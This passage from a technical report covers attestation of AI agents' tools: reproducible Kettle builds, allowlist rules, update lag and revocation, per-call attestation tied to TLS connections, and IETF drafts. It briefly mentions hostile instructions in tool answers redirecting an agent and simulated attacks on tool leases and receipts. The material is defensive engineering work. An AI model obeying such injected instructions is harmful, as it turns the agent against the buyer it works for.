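2. The host starts a new virtual machine from the standard Kettle image, and the processor measures the image as it loads.
3. Kettle fetches the source and dependencies inside that machine and stops if any hash is wrong.
4. The project's ordinary build runs, and Kettle hashes the output files.
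5. Kettle writes a provenance document, which records the source commit, the dependencies, the build tools and the output hashes.
6. Kettle requests an attestation report from the hardware and places the document's hash, together with the nonce, in a field that software may fill. The hardware's signature on the report therefore also covers the document.

To check a tool built this way, a verifier confirms that the report comes from genuine hardware and carries the right nonce, and that the measured machine was running an accepted version of Kettle. It then hashes the provenance document and compares the result with the report, and hashes the tool and compares that with the document. If everything matches, the tool's hash can go on the allowlist without anyone repeating the build.

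All this assumes that the verifier can recognise Kettle. Kettle's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system, the virtual machine image and the Kettle program. Arko and Asad therefore treat an allowlist entry as a set of acceptable measurements, one for each signed release, along with the version, the platform and any firmware level it requires. Even a single release needs more than one measurement if it runs on both AMD and Intel machines, because the two calculate launch measurements differently. A change to the measured firmware adds another value, even if Kettle's own code stays the same.

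The verifier can confirm these measurements because each Kettle release and its virtual machine image are reproducible. It rebuilds the image from public source, calculates the launch measurement and compares it with the published one before adding it to the list. It can instead import a list signed by a third party. This helps the supplier because only Kettle's image has to be reproducible, so the publishers of the 40 tools can keep their ordinary builds.

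Kettle does not establish that a tool is safe. If the source repository contains a backdoor, Kettle builds the tool with the backdoor in it and accurately records the commit it came from. It handles malicious packages from a public registry the same way. The build scripts, which come from the tool's developer, also run in the same virtual machine as Kettle, so hostile scripts could interfere with the program that records the build. Hugenroth and colleagues prevent this by running the build in an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one to Kettle but have not done so yet. A supplier should take this into account when the tool comes from an unknown publisher.

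### Why evidence should list each component separately

The purchasing agent's machine could combine everything it used into a single digest and report only that. The verifier would then need a reference value for each of the 2.8 billion possible selections of 6 tools and their versions.

If the digest depends on the tools' loading order, as the final value of a TPM register does, each selection of six tools has $6! = 720$ possible digests. Sorting the tools before hashing removes this factor but still leaves 2.8 billion possible digests.

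| What the verifier stores | Number of values | Storage at 32 bytes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hash for each tool version | 120 | 3.8 kilobytes |
| One digest for each selection, with the tools sorted | 2.8 billion | 90 gigabytes |
| One digest for each selection and order | 2.0 trillion | 64 terabytes |

The sorted version would be hard to update, although its 90 gigabytes would fit on a laptop. A given tool version appears in 5% of the selections, so replacing it with a new release would change about 140 million digests, compared with one if each tool had its own entry. The verifier also can't tell from a failed match which of the six tools was wrong. And the 2.8 billion digests cover only tasks that use exactly six tools.

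The evidence should therefore list each component with its own hash. As with a measured boot, the hardware can still keep a single running value in a register if the machine also sends the readable log. The verifier then looks up the six tools in its list of 120 entries.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system in which a monitor checks each component separately. Just before the agent's model runs, the monitor compares the model, each pinned tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if any differs. A remote verifier would need to make the same separate comparisons. However, a supplier could not rely on this monitor remotely, because it makes the comparisons in its own process and produces no signed evidence.

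Separate reporting reveals more about the buyer. If the supplier runs its own verifier, it learns which 6 tools the agent used. Sending hashes without names doesn't help, because the verifier has to recognise each hash to approve it. The buyer can instead use the passport model with a verifier that both companies trust. The verifier checks the full list, and the supplier gets only a signed result.

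A Merkle tree lets an agent disclose only part of its list. The tree is built by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left. Kettle uses one for its list of build inputs, so a publisher can prove that one dependency was part of a build without revealing the rest. The purchasing agent could likewise prove that it used an approved pricing tool by sending that tool's entry and at most three other hashes. But this doesn't show that the five hidden tools were acceptable. The other hashes can also reveal a neighbouring tool if its hash is public, unless the agent mixes a random value into each entry.

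The additional evidence is small. If an entry takes about 100 bytes, one entry for each of the six tools takes 600 bytes, and one for each of the 30 calls would take 3 kilobytes. In sample output from Keylime's documentation, the verifier accepts 781 log entries in one check of a machine and 3,042 in another. At the same size per entry, the longer log would take about 300 kilobytes before the agent had called any tools.

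### Four rules for accepting a component

Besides hashes, an allowlist can include rules about who signed a component, who built it, or what it may run alongside. Looser rules take less work, but they make the verifier depend on more people.

| Rule | Whom the verifier relies on | Attack it does not detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact hash | Whoever examined the component and supplied the hash | Malicious code in the version they approved |
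| Publisher's signature and a minimum version | The publisher, and anyone who can use its signing key | A malicious new release |
| Approved builder and source | The build system, and anyone who can change the source | A backdoor in the source or a dependency |
| Permitted combinations only | Whoever approves the combinations | Harm from a combination they wrongly approved |

An exact hash is the strictest test of a single component, but every legitimate release needs a new entry, so the list goes out of date quickly.

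With the signature rule, the verifier stores the publisher's public key and a minimum version, such as 2.1, and accepts any release from that version onwards whose signature matches the key. This would replace the purchasing agent's 120 tool hashes with at most 40 keys and 40 minimum versions. However, the publisher now decides what counts as acceptable, and the verifier no longer catches a rug pull, because the publisher (or a thief with its private key) can sign a malicious version 2.4.

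The minimum version is meant to prevent downgrades. Keylime can accept signatures in place of hashes, but its documentation warns that signatures don't protect against renamed files or against replacing a file with another signed version. An attacker could reinstall an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The signature should therefore cover the component's name and version number as well as its code, so that the attacker can't relabel the old release as 2.4.

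A verifier can avoid relying on the publisher's key by checking how the component was built. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for recording this. Its provenance format identifies the build system, and its three levels describe how well that system resists tampering. At level 1 the record may be unsigned, while level 3 requires isolated builds and signing keys that the build scripts can't reach. A typical rule accepts any component from a named builder at or above a minimum level.

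The rule also has to specify the source, because an honest builder will build an attacker's repository as faithfully as the real one. Arko and Asad advise verifiers to check the requested repository and branch, because an attacker may be able to influence the request. The provenance also records the exact commit the builder fetched. If the rule accepts any commit on the main branch, the verifier trusts everyone who can add code to that branch. A rule that accepts only reviewed commits is nearly as strict as an exact hash and needs nearly as many updates.

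The provenance should identify the finished component by its hash. *Confidential Containers(CoCo) and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA)* (2025) points out that a version tag on a container image can be moved to a different image. Unlike the signature rule, the provenance rule catches a publisher who ships a program that doesn't match its public source, but it misses a backdoor added to the source itself. If an ordinary build service made the component, the verifier also has to trust the service's operators, whereas with Kettle it mainly has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

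### PALAEMON: permitted combinations and approval by several parties

Components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A new interpreter may mishandle an old library. Kurtz and Krawiecka's composition problem arises when one tool reads contracts and another sends messages outside the company. A rule about permitted combinations can exclude both cases.

*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) presents PALAEMON, a service that applies such rules from inside an Intel SGX enclave. PALAEMON attests an application when it starts and releases the application's keys and configuration only if the application satisfies a policy. The policy lists the permitted hashes of the application's enclave, the machines it may run on, and a "tag", a hash covering all the files in its protected file system. For a Python program, the enclave hash identifies the interpreter,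 and the tag covers the scripts and libraries it loads.

The provider of the Python image publishes the pairs of interpreter hash and library tag that it considers safe. The application's owner can permit fewer pairs, for example only those that an outside service has checked. The application runs only with pairs in

$$P_{\text{image}} \cap P_{\text{application}}$$

so both parties have to permit a pair. Suppose the provider permits interpreter 1 with library set A and interpreter 2 with library set B, and the owner permits both pairs. If the provider discovers a flaw in library set A and withdraws the first pair, the application can no longer start with it, even if the owner does nothing.

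For the purchasing agent, a list of every permitted set of 6 tools would again contain billions of values. A team could keep the list shorter by accepting tools individually and listing only the forbidden pairs. Forty tools make 780 pairs, which a team could review, but the list would miss harm that requires three tools. The verifier also has to see every tool the agent used, so this rule can't work with a Merkle proof that reveals only some of them.

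Anyone who can edit the policy can permit anything, and Gregor and colleagues don't trust any single administrator or developer with that power. A PALAEMON policy can name a board of $n$ members and the number who must approve each change. If at most $f$ members are dishonest or careless, then any $f + 1$ approvals include at least one from a member who is neither. A board of five with at most two such members would require three approvals. In practice, policies usually require every member to approve. A policy can also give some members a veto, so the supplier could join the board for the policy that protects its ordering key and block any change it disliked.

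A board member can be a program that analyses the source code and checks the enclave's hash, or an organisation that examines software for its clients. The arrangement fails if $f + 1$ members collude, or if the honest members overlook the same well-hidden backdoor. In tests on a local cluster, attesting an application at start-up took about 15 milliseconds through PALAEMON, compared with 280 to 295 through Intel's attestation service at the time. Approval by a board of people takes much longer, and a new version of a component can't start until enough members have agreed to it.

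## Keeping the list current when components update

While a board considers a new version of a tool, the tool's publisher may already be running it, which leaves the verifier's allowlist stale. The verifier may then reject a legitimate new version because nobody has listed it yet, or keep accepting an old version already known to be unsafe.

Suppose version 2.3.1 of the purchasing agent's freight-quote tool leaks customers' addresses, and the publisher releases 2.3.2 to fix it. If the supplier's verifier still uses a list from before the release, it rejects orders from agents that use the repaired tool and accepts orders from agents that use the leaky one. Correcting both errors requires adding an entry for 2.3.2 and removing the one for 2.3.1.

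People usually notice a wrong rejection sooner than a wrong acceptance, because the buyer complains about a refused order, while an order that came through the leaky tool looks like any other.

### Why a changed hash can't tell an update from an attack

Repairing the freight tool gave it a completely different hash, and adding a backdoor to the old version would have done the same. From the hash, the verifier can determine only that the tool doesn't match the version on its list, not how much changed, who changed it or why.

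A verifier that checks every file a machine loads cannot tell an ordinary security patch from tampering. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021) try to solve this problem for Linux servers in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*. They write that the many false alarms make such monitoring unreliable.

To tell the two apart, the verifier needs, in addition to the hash, an entry that arrived before the new version, a signature from someone it trusts, or a record of how the component was built. Ozga and colleagues considered sending the verifier the new hashes before each installation, but judged this difficult in practice because packages have complex dependencies, a machine's configuration can depend on the order in which it installed them, and nobody can predict when the next security update will appear. Installation order isn't a problem for an agent's tools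 if the evidence lists each one separately, but their updates are no easier to predict.

### Field evidence from Keylime

The best field evidence concerns Keylime, which fails a whole machine if a single file is changed or unlisted. Ruffin, Wang and colleagues studied Keylime in practice in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025). According to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail, causing false alarms. The remedy was to generate the verifier's policy dynamically instead of relying on a fixed list. The 2025 study also found that an attacker could get past the checks undetected.

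Sasaki and colleagues point out that dynamic policies still depend on continuous online monitoring. If a verifier loses contact with whatever generates its policy, it ends up using an old list.

A false alarm can also isolate an uncompromised server. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which a server ran a script that was missing from the list, and Keylime detected it in under a second. Keylime can then revoke the keys that the server uses to encrypt its network traffic or its disk, which in effect isolates the server. This is the right response to an intruder's script, but a legitimate script that nobody had listed would have produced the same mismatch, and a verifier that reacts within a second leaves no time to correct the list.

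The problem was still unsolved in practice in June 2025, when Sturmann and Peters gave the talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*. Based on their work on Keylime, they listed accessible policy generation and methods for handling updates among the things that would make remote attestation feasible.

### Signed and sanitised updates

An earlier remedy was to have the machine report a signature along with each file's hash. Ozga and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 proposal by Berger and others. The verifier then needs only a certificate to check the signatures, instead of a list of every acceptable hash. But Linux distributions would have to change how they make packages, and they have not agreed to do so. Packages also contain installation scripts that change the system's configuration, so the machine can end up with files that no signature covers.

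Ozga and colleagues avoid both obstacles with a trusted software repository (TSR), a server that sits between the machine and the distribution's package repository. An update goes through it like this:

1. TSR asks several mirrors, which hold copies of the official repository, for the latest packages, and accepts a version only if enough of them agree on it.
2. It sanitises each package, which means rewriting unsafe installation scripts so that installation always has the same effect, and adding signatures for the resulting files.
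3. The machine installs the package from TSR with its usual package manager.
4. The machine reports the new hashes with their signatures, and the verifier checks the signatures before accepting the machine's new state.

TSR keeps its signing key inside an Intel SGX enclave because anyone with administrative access to the server could otherwise steal the key and sign malicious packages. In tests, TSR could handle 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories, and the sanitised packages took up 3.6% more space. Sanitising took 1.18 times as long on average inside the enclave. TSR needed up to 2.2 seconds to get agreement from mirrors on three continents.

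The agreement between mirrors protects against the second error. A dishonest mirror can serve an outdated package with a known flaw (a replay attack) or hide an update (a freeze attack). Checking the old package's signature doesn't help, because it is genuine. TSR tolerates $f$ dishonest mirrors out of $2f + 1$, for example two out of five. But it relies on the distribution's maintainers and build machines, so it would sign a malicious official release. Accepting tools based on who signed them has the same weakness.

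Both studies measured servers, not agents, so their results don't carry over directly. A Linux distribution has an official repository with a signed index of current packages, but the purchasing agent's 40 tools may come from dozens of publishers with no common index. An operator who wants something like TSR for tools would first have to build that index.

### How often a task would meet an unlisted version

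A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each tool updates on average every 30 days, at random times and independently of the others. The list lags by $L$ days, meaning that a new version is live for $L$ days before the verifier has an entry for it. A tool is then running an unlisted version if it has updated within the last $L$ days. The chance that one tool has not done so is $e^{-L/30}$, and the chance that a task using $n$ tools meets at least one unlisted version is

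$$P = 1 - e^{-nL/30}$$

| Lag | 6 tools used in the task | All 40 loaded tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 1 day | 18% | 74% |
| 1 week | 75% | Over 99.9% |

The middle column applies if the verifier checks only the tools that the task used. The right-hand column applies if one unlisted tool fails the whole agent, as under Zhou's rule that the complete manifest must match. To keep the chance below 1%, the list can lag by about 72 minutes for 6 tools, but only 11 minutes for 40.

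The 30-day update interval is a round number rather than a measured one. If tools updated weekly, as in Zhou's cost estimate, a one-day lag would affect 58% of six-tool tasks instead of 18%. *MCPEvol-Bench* compares versions but doesn't report the number of days between updates, so it can't be used to get a better figure. Chen and colleagues found that version numbers don't always reflect changes.

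The other assumptions can push the result either way:

- **Independence.** If one publisher releases all six tools together, the chance at a one-day lag is only 3.3%, but all six fail at once. A flaw in a common library can likewise lead many publishers to update on the same day.
- **Immediate rollout.** The formula assumes that every call reaches the new version as soon as it goes live. If only 5% of a tool's servers run it on the first day, and the agent calls each of its six tools five times, the 18% falls to about 4%.
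- **Short tasks.** A tool can also update during the task. If the agent uses all six tools throughout a one-hour task, the hour counts as additional lag, which doubles the 0.8% to about 1.7%.

Frequent false alarms also make a real alarm harder to spot. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a tool that an attacker has altered. With a one-day lag, there would be about 1,800 false alarms for each real one. With a one-hour lag, there would be about 83, which somebody could plausibly investigate.

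### Adding a version before its rollout

The lag disappears if the verifier gets the entry before the new version goes live. A routine release of the freight-quote tool could go like this:

1. The publisher builds version 2.3.2, calculates its measurement and signs an entry for it.
2. The publisher sends the entry to every verifier that accepts the tool, early enough for the slowest of them to load it.
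3. Each verifier adds the entry and keeps the one for 2.3.1.
4. The publisher starts the rollout.
5. Once no server runs 2.3.1 any more, the publisher announces this and the verifiers remove the old entry.

If entries take up to a day to arrive and the publisher sends them a day before the update, $L$ in the formula is zero. Sending entries early is harder for a security fix, because the flawed version stays in use during the wait. For such a fix, the publisher can push the entry directly to the verifiers and begin the update as soon as they confirm receipt.

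A supplier cannot make 40 publishers follow this procedure. If a tool runs on the buyer's own machine, the buyer can hold back a new version until the verifier has an entry for it. For a tool that runs on the publisher's server, the buyer can only ask for notice of updates or find a publisher who gives it.

The overlap in steps 3 to 5 is necessary because a gradual rollout leaves several versions live at once. Suppose the verifier deletes version 2.3.1 from the list while half of the tool's servers still run it. An agent that makes five calls to the tool, each to a random server, has a 97% chance of reaching the old version at least once.

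When the new version fixes a security flaw, the verifier accepts a tool known to be unsafe throughout the overlap. If the buyer runs 100 tasks a day and each uses 6 of the 40 tools, chosen at random, about 15 tasks a day use the freight tool. A three-day overlap exposes up to 45 tasks to the leak. The supplier can reduce the harm by refusing to release customers' addresses to an agent that reports 2.3.1, while still honouring orders that don't need them.

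Each entry should also have an expiry date, so that a forgotten version doesn't stay acceptable. The list as a whole needs one too, because an attacker who can block the verifier's updates can carry out a freeze attack on the list itself, so that the verifier keeps accepting versions that everyone else has rejected. If the verifier refuses to use an expired list, the attack can last only until the list's expiry date.

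Each list has to stay valid long enough to cover ordinary failures. If the publisher signs a new list every 6 hours and each list is valid for 24, an attacker can reuse an old list for at most a day, and the publisher's signing service can be down for 18 hours before honest agents start to fail.

### Revoking a version and clearing old results

To revoke a version, the verifier should delete its entry and record its hash as forbidden. If the verifier only deletes the entry, the old version becomes unknown, and a lenient rule for unknown versions might let it back in. Deletion also has no effect if the verifier accepts anything with the publisher's signature. In that case, it has to raise the minimum version or check the forbidden hashes before signatures.

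If someone steals the publisher's signing key, the verifier should stop trusting the key itself. A Keylime policy can list keys as well as file hashes, so removing one key can affect every file that depends on it. The publisher then has to re-sign its legitimate versions with a new key, and until it does, the verifier treats them the same as malicious releases.

Revoking a version can reasonably require fewer approvals than adding one, because a wrong addition can expose data, whereas a wrong revocation usually only interrupts work. But if one person can revoke any version, one dishonest or careless person can stop the agent. A board could let one member suspend a version for a day and require the usual number of approvals to make the suspension permanent.

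Changing the list does not affect results the verifier has already issued. Verifiers and relying parties have good reason to keep them because setting up a connection can be slow. Sasaki and colleagues measured a median of 1.3 seconds with their form of attestation, compared with under 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. If the supplier's server accepted the agent at 9:00 with a result valid for an hour, and the verifier revokes the freight tool at 9:10, the server may accept orders from the leaky version for another 50 minutes.

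*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes how to clear such results in a system that checks the integrity of resources that web pages load. When an administrator changes a policy, the server can discard its stored decisions under that policy and check each resource again at the next request. Clients keep their own copies of decisions, which the server cancels with a push notification or in its reply to a heartbeat, a short message that the client sends regularly.

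The supplier's server could do the same with a heartbeat every minute, but it would also have to stop relying on stored results when the replies stop. In the passport model, the agent carries the signed result and the verifier can't take it back, so the result should expire quickly, or the relying party should check a list of revoked results before accepting it.

The supplier may also want to find the orders it accepted before the revocation. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes keeping a tamper-resistant log of each machine's key registration and of the attestation policy over time. If an attacker compromises a registration, the log shows which past attestation records depended on it. Similarly, a dated record of the allowlist would let the supplier find the decisions that relied on version 2.3.1.

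### What to do with an unknown version

Even with good notice, some versions will arrive before they are on the list. The operator should decide beforehand whether to block an unknown version, confine it or send it for approval.

| Response | If the version is harmless | If the version is malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | The agent works without the tool until somebody lists the version | The tool receives no data and returns none |
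| Confine | The agent can do part of the job | The tool sees little sensitive data, but can still return false answers or hostile instructions |
| Send for approval | The task waits for a reviewer | The outcome depends on the reviewer |

The buyer's gate can apply any of these before the agent calls the tool. The supplier's verifier may not receive the tool's version until the order arrives, after the tool has run. The supplier can then refuse the order, accept it up to a smaller amount, or hold it for review.

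*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* describes the trade-off for web pages. Blocking a harmless resource that has changed may break the page until somebody updates the policy, but administrators can easily investigate what the system blocked. Allowing recently changed resources may let a malicious script load. The same reasoning favours blocking a changed tool that can make payments or read contracts. An operator might reasonably confine a changed tool that converts currencies.

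The gate could confine the freight tool by sending it only the postcodes and the weight, without the customer's name or the contract. This limits what a malicious version can steal. The tool's answer still enters the model's context, where a hostile instruction could redirect the agent, so the gate should also restrict the answer, for instance to a single price within a plausible range.

Another rule is to block every new version for a few days, in the hope that somebody else discovers a malicious release first. The same work on web pages includes a similar sample policy that denies resources from recently registered domains. With a three-day wait for tools, 45% of six-tool tasks would encounter a version that was still blocked. The rule is practical mainly where the buyer hosts the tools and can keep running the old versions. Security fixes need an exception, and the verifier should require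 good evidence that a release is a security fix, since attackers would also want to use the exception.

Reviewers can keep up with approvals if they approve each version once, rather than each task that uses it. If each of 40 tools is updated every 30 days, there are about 40 new versions a month to review. With 100 tasks a day and a one-day delay in listing new versions, about 540 tasks a month would use an unlisted version, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. If nobody answers a request in time, the gate should block the version.

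## Attesting each component at the moment it is called

An up-to-date allowlist gives the verifier the acceptable versions of the freight-quote tool, but it doesn't show which version answered the agent's call at 9:25. If the tool runs on its publisher's servers, the buyer needs per-call attestation, which is evidence from the machine that handles the call, tied to that call. The tool's machine is now the attester, and the buyer's gate is the relying party. The supplier becomes involved later, when its server receives the order and has to determine which components contributed to it.

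OAuth, the usual way to give one program limited access to another company's service, establishes that the agent may call the freight server. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACLE-MCP* that it doesn't establish what software then runs the call. The agent's access token still works if the publisher has gone back to a vulnerable version or is passing requests through an undeclared proxy.

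### One call, step by step

Suppose the model proposes a call to the freight tool with two postcodes and a weight, and the tool's publisher runs it in a TEE. The call can then go like this:

1. The gate resolves the tool's name to one server, one tool definition and a set of acceptable measurements. Ordinary code does this from the allowlist, because the model could pick up a false address from a hostile document.
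2. The gate opens an encrypted connection, gets a nonce from its verifier, and sends the server the nonce and a hash of the request it wants to make. It keeps the request itself back.
3. The tool's machine measures the tool's code. It signs the measurements together with the nonce, the request's hash and a value derived from the connection.
4. The gate forwards this evidence to the verifier, which checks the signature and the nonce, looks up each measurement and returns a result.
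5. The gate checks that the connection value and the request's hash are the ones it expects, and sends the request over the same connection.
6. The tool runs. Its machine returns the answer with a receipt, which is a signature over the hashes of the request and the answer.
7. The gate checks the receipt, stores it with the verifier's result, and passes the answer to the model.

If a check fails before step 5, only time is lost, because the buyer's data leaves in step 5 and the tool's answer reaches the model in step 7. There are few enough plausible postcodes and weights that the server could hash them all and find the match, so the gate should add a random value to the request before hashing it in step 2.

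In this procedure the buyer makes the last check, but Ding and colleagues move it to the provider's side, next to the tool. Once the verifier has approved the tool's machine, a separate service issues a lease, a short-lived signed permission for a narrowly defined call. The lease specifies the approved machine, the caller's key, the tool and operation, limits on the arguments, and the other services that the tool may contact. A program in front of the tool checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. The buyer then has to trust that program, so a sceptical buyer would want its hash in the evidence. The provider must also leave no other route to the tool.

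### What each binding prevents

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets both ends of a connection derive extra secret values that nobody else can calculate. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, use such a value to bind evidence to a connection that is already open. The attesting machine calculates

$$b = H\big(pk \,\|\, \text{TLS-Exporter}(\text{"Attestation"},\, c,\, 32)\big)$$

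where $pk$ is the public key in the machine's certificate, $c$ is the context of the request for evidence, which carries the verifier's nonce, and 32 is the length of the derived value in bytes. The machine includes $b$ in its evidence. The relying party calculates $b$ at its own end of the connection and compares the two. Evidence from another connection, or for an older nonce, gives a different value.

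The evidence must also contain a hash of $pk$, and the design assumes that the matching private key is created in the TEE and never leaves it. Otherwise an operator could handle the connection on an ordinary machine and use the TEE only to produce evidence. A load balancer that decrypts traffic outside the TEE creates the same problem, so a publisher who spreads calls over many machines must ensure that each connection ends inside the TEE of one of them.

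Evidence should be bound to the connection as well as to a key. Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, tied its evidence only to a temporary TLS key. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker who extracted that key could relay the attested session and impersonate the genuine service. Extracting the key requires physical access to the server or an attack on the processor. The design flaw affected every release from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and no patch was available when the notice came out in March 2026.

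The connection value covers a whole connection, which may carry many calls. The hashes of the request and response tie the evidence to a particular call. They also give the buyer something to show the supplier, since TLS protects an answer in transit but leaves no signed record of who sent it.

| What the signed data includes | Attack that becomes possible without it |
| --- | --- |
| Nonce | The server replays evidence from before an intruder changed the tool |
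| Value derived from the connection | An impostor relays the challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's evidence |
| Hash of a key that exists only in the TEE | The TEE supplies the evidence while an ordinary machine handles the data |
| Caller's key, in a lease | Another client uses a stolen lease |
| Hash of the request | Someone uses the approval of a price enquiry to make a booking |
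| Hash of the response | Someone alters the quoted price, and the buyer can't prove what the tool answered |

Ding and colleagues tested several such checks by removing them one at a time. The complete system blocked all 190 simulated attacks. Without the caller's key, it let through 20 attacks, all of which used stolen or transferred permissions. Without the freshness check, it let through 20 attacks of another kind. Without the receipt check, it accepted 40 answers whose receipts were missing, forged or for a different result. Each check stopped attacks that the others missed, but the counts can't be used to rank the checks by importance because they depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote. The receipts also summarise which other services the tool contacted, but cover only services that the provider declares or whose traffic it controls.

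### The gap between check and use

Evidence describes a machine at the time of measurement, but the tool runs later, after messages have crossed the network and the verifier has checked the evidence. If someone changes the tool in that interval, the evidence still passes and the altered tool receives the call. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Ding and colleagues tested limits on the age of the verifier's result. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, their system blocked every simulated attack of this kind. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at 5 seconds it blocked none. These percentages depend on the delays built into the simulated attacks, one of which waited 350 milliseconds. An attacker who changed the tool 10 milliseconds after the check would get past even the 50-millisecond limit. That limit is also hard to achieve outside a laboratory, since a message from Europe to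 the United States and back takes longer than 50 milliseconds.

For ordinary updates, a much longer gap is tolerable. If a tool changes on average once every 30 days, a result that is an hour old will be out of date about 0.14% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't change the tool at a random moment. According to the IETF working draft edited by Mihalcea, frequent attestation can shorten the exposure but cannot eliminate it.

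How much of the gap remains depends on how the tool changes. If the publisher or an intruder replaces the whole machine, the new machine doesn't have the private key from the old one's TEE, so it can't continue the connection and the call fails. Binding the evidence to the connection therefore protects against replacement even if the evidence is a few seconds old.

Changes inside the running machine are harder to detect. A tool server may load a new plug-in, or an intruder may exploit a bug and alter the program in memory. If the server's measured software records every plug-in in a register before loading it, the gate can check for new plug-ins by requesting evidence before and after the call. Software can only extend the register, so identical values mean the server recorded no new code in between. A restart would reset the register, but it would also break the connection. The second check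 comes too late to protect the data in the request, but the gate can still withhold a doubtful answer from the model. Neither check detects an exploit that leaves no measurement in the register.

### When to attest again

If the gate attests before every call, the purchasing agent's task needs 30 exchanges. At a median of 1.3 seconds each, which Sasaki and colleagues measured for an attested connection, they would add 39 seconds to the task. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that works for an hour, but it isn't for one that answers a waiting customer.

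The alternatives are to attest again when something changes, when the previous result expires, or before high-impact actions. In the comparison below, the agent calls each of its 6 tools 5 times, once every 12 minutes.

| When the gate attests | Exchanges in the task | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every call | 30 | A change between the check and the end of the call |
| First use, then after a change | 6, plus one for each change | A change that nobody reports |
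| When a 30-minute result expires | 12 | A change within the 30 minutes |
| Before high-impact calls only | 3, if three calls handle contracts or commit money | A false answer from any of the other 27 |

A compromised machine can't be relied on to report that it has changed, so attesting only on change, though it seems the most efficient option, requires something that monitors the running system and reports to the outside. *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era*, a page by Invary, which sells such monitoring, describes a framework for this that Invary, MITRE and Fr0ntierX have released for public review. The framework separates evidence about the platform, the installed software and the running state. Evidence about the running state has had the least structure so far, and until verifiers can rely on it, attestation results also need an expiry date.

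Ding and colleagues match the checks on each call to its risk. A low-risk read can go ahead with ordinary OAuth. A medium-risk call needs a lease, but may rely on a recent result from the verifier. A high-risk call needs fresher evidence, a shorter or single-use lease, and a receipt if the policy requires one. If the system isn't sure how risky a call is, it may raise the call's risk class but not lower it. In their tests, reusing results within the permitted age cut the number of calls to the verifier from 210 to 27 without letting any attack through. It reduced 95th-percentile latency by less than 2 milliseconds, but only because the verifier was simulated, and the reduction would be much larger with real hardware.

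Attesting only before high-impact actions can miss the earlier tool calls that an agent's action depends on. Suppose the supplier requests fresh evidence when the order arrives at 10:00. The evidence can show that the buyer's agent is in an acceptable state at 10:00, but the order may depend on a freight quote from 9:25, and the machine that ran the quote tool may no longer exist. Nobody can attest that call afterwards, so the gate has to collect the evidence at 9:25 and keep it, even though asking for a quote looked harmless.

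For the purchasing agent, it would be reasonable to attest each tool at its first use, reuse the result for a few minutes, discard it as soon as anyone reports a change, and require a new attestation exchange before the gate releases a contract or commits money. Calls whose answers are used in the order should have receipts, whatever their risk class.

### Jiang and Wang's requirements, and their successor

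A standard would let two companies do all this without designing their own messages. In November 2025, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, submitted a short draft to the IETF about agents that change their models, tools or policies while a TLS connection stays open. It contains two requirements:

- Before a high-impact operation over an existing connection, a peer must be able to obtain fresh evidence. The evidence must belong to that connection and reflect both the platform and the current state of the agent, as far as that state matters for the decision.
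- The mechanism should be lightweight and dynamic, and should not necessarily need a full new TLS handshake.

They use "the state of the agent" to mean its manifest of models, tools and policies, and any runtime context it has committed to. They also advise limiting how long evidence is valid in a session, and attesting again when it expires or when someone detects a relevant change. They define no messages or formats, and leave each relying party to decide which operations are high-impact.

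The draft was an individual contribution for information only, and it expired on 17 May 2026. Both of its requirements appear in the July 2026 text of a broader document about attestation and secure connections. That text, edited by Mihalcea, cites Jiang and Wang. Jiang co-authored an early version of the document, *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), which an IETF working group called SEAT has since adopted.

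The wording has changed in two ways that matter to an implementer. The peer now "must present" fresh evidence before a high-impact operation, where Jiang and Wang required only that the other side could obtain it. The evidence must also reflect whatever affects the service's behaviour, such as enabled capabilities, policy configuration and runtime permissions. Jiang and Wang's draft describes the agent's state in terms of models, tools and policies, though not in the requirement itself. The new examples include neither models nor tools, so evidence could arguably satisfy the requirement without a hash for either.

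IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists this document, in a version dated 15 September 2026, as the only one the working group has adopted. It sets out goals and leaves the protocol to other documents. The method of Sardar and colleagues would meet the second requirement because it requests evidence inside an open connection, but it is still one of several competing drafts that the group has not endorsed. To avoid races between reconnecting and attesting, it forbids resuming an earlier TLS session, so an agent that frequently reconnects must complete a full handshake each time.

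MCP would also need its own addition. A related IETF draft explains that the underlying TLS mechanism leaves each application protocol to define how it carries requests for evidence and the replies. For now, a buyer and a tool publisher have to agree on those messages privately.

### Omega: measuring the large components once

Hashing a language model for every call would be wasteful, since the weights are large and rarely change. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a cloud platform that measures such components once and attests only the new parts of each request. The paper calls this differential attestation.

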